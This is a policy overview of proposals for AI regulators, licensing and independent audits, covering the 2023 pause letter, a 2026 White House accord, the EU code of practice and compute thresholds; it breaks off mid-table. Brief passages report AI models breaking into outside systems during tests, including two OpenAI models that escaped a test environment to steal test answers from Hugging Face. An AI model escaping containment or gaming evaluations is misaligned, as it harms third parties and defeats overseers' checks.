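# Regulators, Licenses and Independent Audits for Advanced AI: Proposals Made by Developers and Policymakers

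## What was proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

AI governance covers the rules and institutions through which governments, companies and outside experts try to control how people build and use AI. Part of it deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which several laws and bills define by the computing power used to train them. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. Since 2023, developers, legislators and researchers have proposed ways to oversee these companies, including a dedicated regulator, licenses and independent audits.

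### The 2023 letter and the first responses

Many of these ideas appeared side by side in an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 March 2023. Its best-known demand was a halt of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A later passage concerned government. Developers, in the letter's words, "must work with policymakers to dramatically accelerate development of robust AI governance systems". At a minimum the signers wanted:

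- capable new regulators that deal only with AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and records of origin, to tell synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

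The letter named each item without explaining how it would work. It gave a little more detail on audits. AI labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signers first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Three weeks after the letter, the institute added some of the detail it lacked in a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Under the brief's proposals, accredited outside auditors would have to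 certify high-risk systems before deployment, and developers would have to show that they had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained to get the certificate. National agencies would decide which systems they oversaw, require impact assessments and have the power to act on the results. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

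The letter got a cool reception in Washington at first. Lawmakers mostly kept quiet, TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that week. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the existing Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding guideline. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the country needed to upgrade efforts already underway rather than build a fundamentally new regime. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the letter's premise and said the letter fed hype.

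The UK government had already chosen a plan without a new regulator. On 29 March it published a white paper, announced in *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, that left AI to existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority. Ministers had consulted on the approach the year before, so the white paper was not a response to the letter, but it directly conflicted with the first item on the list.

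European lawmakers responded more warmly. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called for a world summit on AI, according to The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). In their statement, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they distanced themselves from the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message. They also promised rules within the Act for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which others can adapt to many tasks.

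By mid-May, some US senators also supported the idea of a regulator. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take that license away. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who backed a federal AI agency at that hearing included Democrats and a Republican, Lindsey Graham.

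No developer paused. Looking back after a year, Aguirre (2024) noted in *The Pause Letter* that there had been more than 30,000 signatures and a good deal of government activity. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act. Aguirre still judged the most powerful systems largely ungoverned. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025.

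### Why a regulator at all

A regulator costs money and slows companies down, so its supporters have to show that something goes wrong without one. Their main arguments are about what developers know that others do not, and about who gets hurt.

A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and which safeguards failed. Outsiders see only the product and the documents the company chooses to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that these documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or let a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon are themselves dangerous, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Outsiders also cannot use some models because the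 developer keeps them for internal use, meaning use inside the company, often before any public release.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars to explain how hidden quality distorts a market even when nobody lies. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars keep them off the market and the average drops further. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work that customers cannot observe.

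The other part of the argument concerns harm to outsiders. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who may never have bought anything from the developer. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. The precaution is worth $500 million to society. If the developer would bear only $5 billion of the damage, the precaution is worth $50 million to the developer, and a company that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

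Both points apply to chemical plants as well as AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, added three reasons specific to frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Users find ways around safeguards after release. Models also spread beyond the people given access to them. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites. A regulator that steps in only once a model is on sale may therefore be too late.

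Anderljung and colleagues also differ from the British plan of March 2023, which relied on existing regulators. Those regulators oversee particular uses, such as medicine or lending, so they can address dangers that arise in those uses. Anderljung and colleagues accept the value of sector rules but expect them to miss some of the most severe risks, because a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises could use a general-purpose model to do harm. Much of the disagreement over a dedicated AI regulator is about how much of the risk existing regulators would miss.

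They also concede that rules written early may lock in immature practices and burden research that would make models safer. An agency short of experts has to rely on the companies to understand the technology, which invites regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. There is also some evidence that voluntary outside scrutiny can work. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. But such testing depends on the developer's consent, so it does not cover companies that refuse. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the examining, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for the technical skill. The case for outside checks is thus stronger than the case for any particular way of arranging them.

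### Standard, registration, evaluation, audit, license

People often use the words "regulator", "license" and "audit" loosely in debates about AI, so a proposal can sound much stricter or milder than it is. The example of a restaurant is enough to show how they differ.

A standard is a stated requirement for judging a product or practice. "Chicken must reach 74 °C in the middle" is a standard. An AI standard might require a developer to test every new model for hacking ability before release.

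Registration is a duty to file information with a regulator, which neither approves the activity nor judges whether it is safe. A restaurant owner, for example, sends the local authority a name and an address. A frontier developer might report that it has begun to train a large model. This information helps the regulator know where to look.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The cook's equivalent is a thermometer in the chicken. Testers might give a model a copy of a company network and record how far it breaks in. The result is a measurement, and it becomes a pass or a fail only when a standard supplies the threshold. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for examining an organization as well as a model.)

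A safety audit is an examination of a developer's models, practices and safety claims against a stated standard, done by an outside auditor with no stake in the company. The auditor would test the models, read non-public records and interview staff. The auditor would also want to see the developer's safety framework, which is its own written rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. Certification is the auditor's formal statement that the company met the standard. Some proposals would have the government license private auditors to do this work. An auditor licensed in this way is called an independent verification organization (IVO).

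A license is official permission that a company must have before it may do something. A restaurant, for example, needs a liquor license to sell wine, and the authority that issued the license can later withdraw it. In AI, a license might be required to train, use or release a model, or to act as an auditor.

An audit works much like a license when the law forbids deploying a model without an auditor's certificate, even though a private firm issues the certificate. The Future of Life Institute proposed such a rule in April 2023. If developers can legally sell a model without an audit, the audit only informs people.

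### Before harm or after it, voluntary or binding

Lawyers use *ex ante* for measures that apply before harm occurs, such as food rules that let an inspector close a dirty kitchen. They use *ex post* for measures that apply afterward, such as liability, which lets a poisoned customer sue. A fine for breaking a safety rule falls somewhere between the two, because the regulator can impose it after the breach but before anyone is harmed. Licensing acts earliest, since the company needs approval before it begins.

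Liability applies only after a risk has caused harm, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) counts as an advantage because it lowers the chance of overregulation. Courts also don't have to predict which dangers matter. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful in advance if it expects to be caught and to pay damages.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. Much of the debate concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for which each law or bill sets its own threshold. A company with $10 billion has no financial reason to prevent the last $90 billion of a $100 billion harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects compulsory insurance to correct this problem reliably for smaller frontier developers but not by much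 for the largest, whose own assets are already enormous. Payment also cannot reverse a death, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that regulation is needed alongside liability because liability cannot prevent every harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that liability has a vital role in AI generally but is weakest as a way to govern the development of frontier models.

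The two approaches can support each other. A court can use a standard written in advance to decide what counted as reasonable care, and an audit report as evidence of whether the developer took it.

A rule is binding if breaking it has legal consequences, and voluntary if a company can drop it without any. Whether a rule is binding doesn't depend on whether it applies before or after harm. A developer's promise to test before release applies before harm and may still be voluntary, while liability applies after harm and is binding. Voluntary rules are quick to adopt and easy to revise. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules could lay the groundwork for law but doubted they would be enough for frontier models. One reason for doubt is that developers that pay for precautions are at a disadvantage against competitors that don't, and the public stays exposed to whichever company is least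 careful.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires a license to develop or release a frontier model. The White House has a nonbinding accord with six companies, which have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 6 December 2026). Members of Congress have written several bills, including a Senate draft, reported in September, that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks after that report, the negotiations were stuck (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, which federal law could preempt, or displace. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a House draft would do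 so for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026).

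## How developers and policymakers write rules together

The White House accord is the newest example of companies and officials writing AI rules together, and it leaves the companies more freedom than the alternatives would. In the European Union, companies helped write a code backed by a statute. The head of Google DeepMind wants an industry body to set standards under a public agency's supervision. A government agency can also write rules itself after taking public comments. Because companies have some say in all of these arrangements, critics worry that they will shape the rules for their own benefit.

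### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies' signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Because the accord is voluntary, it needed no vote in Congress or public comment period.

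The companies agreed to set up four layers of checks on frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the fixes happen

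The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also keep their models from breaking into computer systems. Mascellino connects that promise with several recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord has no penalties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies had to police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signers left open the possibility that lawmakers would turn the four steps into law "over time". The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and good practice.

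Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that he did not say what powers the group would have.

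The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. They discussed no new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, and that Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other failures. The leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but named no punishment.

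On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is softer, because the White House said only that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan noted. Because the January standards are internal, an auditor may end up checking each company against its own rules unless the companies agree on a common set.

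Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged. They also quoted Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on technology and society, who argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

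The companies still have some reasons to keep their word, because the administration can act against them in other ways. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Ferguson's agency can also sue companies that deceive consumers, possibly including one that advertised an audit it never had. Neither threat comes from the accord, and both depend on whether the officials in office at the time want to act.

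### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example, but the Act gives little detail about how. Article 56 leaves the detail to a code of practice and makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for organizing it.

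The AI Office chose independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the code. Almost 1,000 people and organizations, including companies, academics and civil society groups, took part when the work began in September 2024, and they commented on three drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Companies influenced the wording, but the Commission and a board of member states' representatives made the final decision on whether the code was adequate, on 1 August.

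Each company could choose whether to sign the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI were among the first to accept all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

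Meta's refusal to sign the code carries no penalty in itself, but the company must still comply with the Act. Companies that sign and follow the code have a recognized way to show compliance. Others must show it by some other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Act allows the Commission to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power that was to begin in August 2026. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, its maximum fine would be close to $5 billion.

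Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that private workshops gave developers a channel that civil society lacked. Rights groups were also alarmed by a change to the code. The second draft required every developer of a top model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose whether to assess. The timing of the change is consistent with industry pressure but doesn't prove it, since the chairs also had to keep the code within the limits of the Act.

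### An industry body under public supervision

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Developers would give it new models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would write benchmarks for measuring risk, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) explains. It would use them to test for dangerous abilities and to check whether users could get around a model's safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* says the plan covers foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. If testers found a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's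 *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers, as his template. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and watches the markets for manipulation (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its members fund it through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

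FINRA's authority comes from federal securities law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to be a member, so it cannot simply leave to avoid a rule. Industry people do much of the drafting through FINRA's staff and committees, but the SEC publishes the draft for comment, and most rules take effect only if the SEC approves them. FINRA can fine a member or expel it, and the member can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

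A voluntary AI body would lack most of that. A developer could withhold a model or ignore a bad result, and the other members could do little about it. FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can discipline one without losing much of its income, while a body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten large members. If one of them paid a fifth of the budget, the staff would have an obvious reason to go easy on it.

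Competing AI developers that agree to slow down by holding back their products risk breaking federal antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. An AI standards body without a similar statute could not count on the same protection.

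The FINRA model also has a legal weakness. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body cannot have such power without government review. Congress could address this in an AI law by having a public agency review serious penalties before they take effect, though this would make the penalties somewhat slower.

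Hassabis's proposal was popular in the industry, and its supporters included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. A week after the announcement, Kahn (2026) reported growing support in *A FINRA for AI?*. By then the White House was reviewing a plan on the same template that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. The accord the White House obtained in September includes his idea of shared standards, but under it each company hires its own auditor and no common body tests the models.

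### Agency rulemaking

American agencies make most binding federal rules through a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Congress first passes a law that gives an agency authority over a subject. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may send comments. The agency must consider them and explain the final rule in writing. People affected by the rule can ask a court to strike it down because the agency exceeded its authority or reasoned arbitrarily. Companies usually comment at length, but the agency decides what goes into the rule. A company that breaks the final rule can face penalties if Congress has provided for them.

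The government began to use this procedure for frontier models in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter on large training runs and safety tests. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. A new administration can easily end a proposed rule that rests on a President's order.

Rulemaking can also be slow. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 58 major workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. Workplace safety is an unusually slow field, and agencies can skip the comment period in an emergency, but even two years is a long time in AI. Congress could help by setting the main duties in the statute and letting the agency update the technical details.

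An agency can also involve companies before it proposes a rule. In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed in 1990, representatives of industry and other interests try to agree on a draft with officials, and the agency then puts it out for public comment. Supporters expected fewer delays and lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) compared negotiated rules with ordinary ones and found no real saving in time and no drop in litigation. A frontier AI agency might still want to negotiate to draw on developers' technical knowledge, but it shouldn't expect to finish sooner.

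### What the companies have asked for

Company requests have changed considerably since Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before releasing a model. A company can consistently want a licensing agency for future systems and light rules for present ones, but lawmakers who heard only his 2023 testimony would have had a poor idea of which rules OpenAI would support.

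By the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading companies agreed that frontier models needed some outside check, but they disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opened, while Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

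Two weeks after the Hassabis proposal, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. According to experts cited by Nolan, competitors would ask for this together because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so it wants someone neutral to check that the others are slowing down too.

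The statement followed a security failure at OpenAI. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The incident may be part of why OpenAI also changed its position on audits. On 15 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

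A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down the improvement of AI so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Altman and Musk responded favorably. On the day of the accord, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model.

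On 30 November Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He would also limit the speed of AI research done by AI, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models builds the next. His last principle calls for a broader power to pace progress at the frontier. He still thinks stopping AI development would be neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily, and embedded evaluators have started work there. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside the company.

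### How regulatory capture works

A regulator can come to serve the interests of the industry it oversees even if no one takes a bribe. Companies usually have more information, more lobbyists and better-paid jobs to offer than anyone else who deals with the regulator, and over time these advantages can influence what officials know and whom they listen to.

Regulators depend on companies for information, especially in AI. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's models, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. A regulator relying on OpenAI's report would therefore have learned of the intrusion later than Hugging Face did. The warning system that the White House task force is building will also rely on companies. Regulators face a similar problem with standards, because the people who know which tests are practical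 mostly work for the developers, and outsiders find it hard to defend a test that those people call impractical.

Companies and their executives also try to influence policy by lobbying and funding election campaigns. In May 2026, Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on government testing of AI models, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed in June set up a voluntary review and gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic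 gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

While still in government, officials may go easy on a company that might later hire them. The evidence from other fields is mixed. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later took private jobs had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. The results may differ because a company that needs approval may prefer to hire a lenient official, while a law firm may prefer a tough one.

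The most direct study of capture in AI policy is by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy and how they went about it. The researchers then counted how many of the interviews brought up each channel of influence:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
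|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for instance by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies and people | 7 |
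| Media capture | Influencing what the press reports | 7 |

The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting more often than lobbying, which suggests that a record of meetings with officials would miss much of the companies' influence. The seventeen interviews show where informed people believe that influence lies, but they cannot measure how large it is. They also took place before the bills and accords of 2026 existed.

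### Do the leading companies want to keep out rivals?

Critics often accuse AI developers of wanting strict rules because only large companies could afford to follow them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) had already argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one benefit they seek is control over the entry of new competitors.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Sacks said in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both men had interests of their own, since Meta was giving away its models at the time and Sacks spoke for an administration that opposed new rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation and agrees with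 Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he asks why the head of the leading company should decide how fast everyone develops AI.

There is good evidence that rules can hurt small firms more than large ones. A legal department or a testing team costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers in the weeks after the law took effect, and that Google gained market share from the other suppliers. Neither study shows that Google sought the law for this purpose, and a rule can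 reduce competition even if no company shaped it for its own benefit.

The usual reply is that frontier rules apply only to companies that can spend enormous sums on training, so a start-up with a small model has no obligations under them. This answers much of the objection as long as the threshold stays high, but it is less reassuring for companies about to cross it, or for developers who release their weights openly and cannot control what users do afterward.

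Another reply is that the leading companies have not consistently supported strict rules, as one would expect if those rules benefited them. OpenAI lobbied for lighter treatment in Europe, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code. In March 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House for a voluntary federal arrangement that would displace state AI laws. This record fits better with the fears of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, who mostly expected capture to produce too little regulation. Anthropic is a harder case, because it has asked for binding rules more often than its competitors and would probably find them easier to meet. Amodei acknowledges that his company's advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture. His motives are hard to test from outside, but lawmakers can more easily check whether a given clause reduces a risk and whether a new competitor could afford to comply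 with it.

### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research and policy groups, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society, and procedural protections in how officials make decisions. They did not test any of these proposals, and other evidence for them is uneven.

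The government tests that Brundage and colleagues describe give some support for having expertise inside government. They suggest that officials with skill and access can learn things for themselves, but they did not address whether such officials also resist pressure from the companies. The patent study gives a reason to make officials wait before they join a company they have overseen, though the SEC study suggests that a strict ban could drive away capable people for little gain.

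Opening the process to everyone doesn't ensure that everyone has equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared proposed and final rules at several US agencies and found that the agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, with no similar response to other commenters. This may be because businesses send more detailed comments, or more of them. Funding independent experts to prepare comments might narrow the gap, but there is less evidence for this remedy than for the problem.

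Publishing successive drafts takes little effort and leaves a record. The chairs of the EU's code published theirs, so rights groups could see that discrimination had moved to the optional list of risks while there was still time to object. They objected, but the final code still left discrimination off the list of risks that every developer of a top model must assess.

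## Which models and companies are covered, and at what stage

Whether a rule burdens small companies depends largely on whom it covers. Lawmakers must decide what to regulate, which criteria bring a model or company under the rules, and when in a model's lifecycle the duties begin.

Policymakers can regulate AI models, companies or uses. A rule for models might require a safety test of every new one. A rule for companies might require good security throughout the business. A rule for uses applies to whoever uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. Rules on AI discrimination mostly concern uses, as Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, while frontier AI laws deal with models and the companies that train them.

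California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they reserve their strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. A developer can avoid those duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

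### Calculating training compute

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total for a model is its training compute. Developers can estimate it before they start, with a standard formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the estimate.

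For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

This is just over the American threshold. With 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵, and the model would fall outside the definition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies will stop just short of the threshold to avoid being covered.

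After the initial training run, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bipartisan bill that OpenAI partly endorsed in September, adds the operations used in both to the model's total. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its initial run and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore count as a frontier model. The formula above underestimates the operations used in reinforcement learning, because the computer must also generate the attempts, which takes about two more operations per active parameter for each token.

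Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the initial training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it will rarely push a model above the threshold. Later training can still change a model substantially. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. Under a law that counted only the initial run, both models would have the same computing total.

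### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. A company comes under the bill when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold. Its duties then depend on its size over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates' money as well as its own:

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
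|---|---|---|---|
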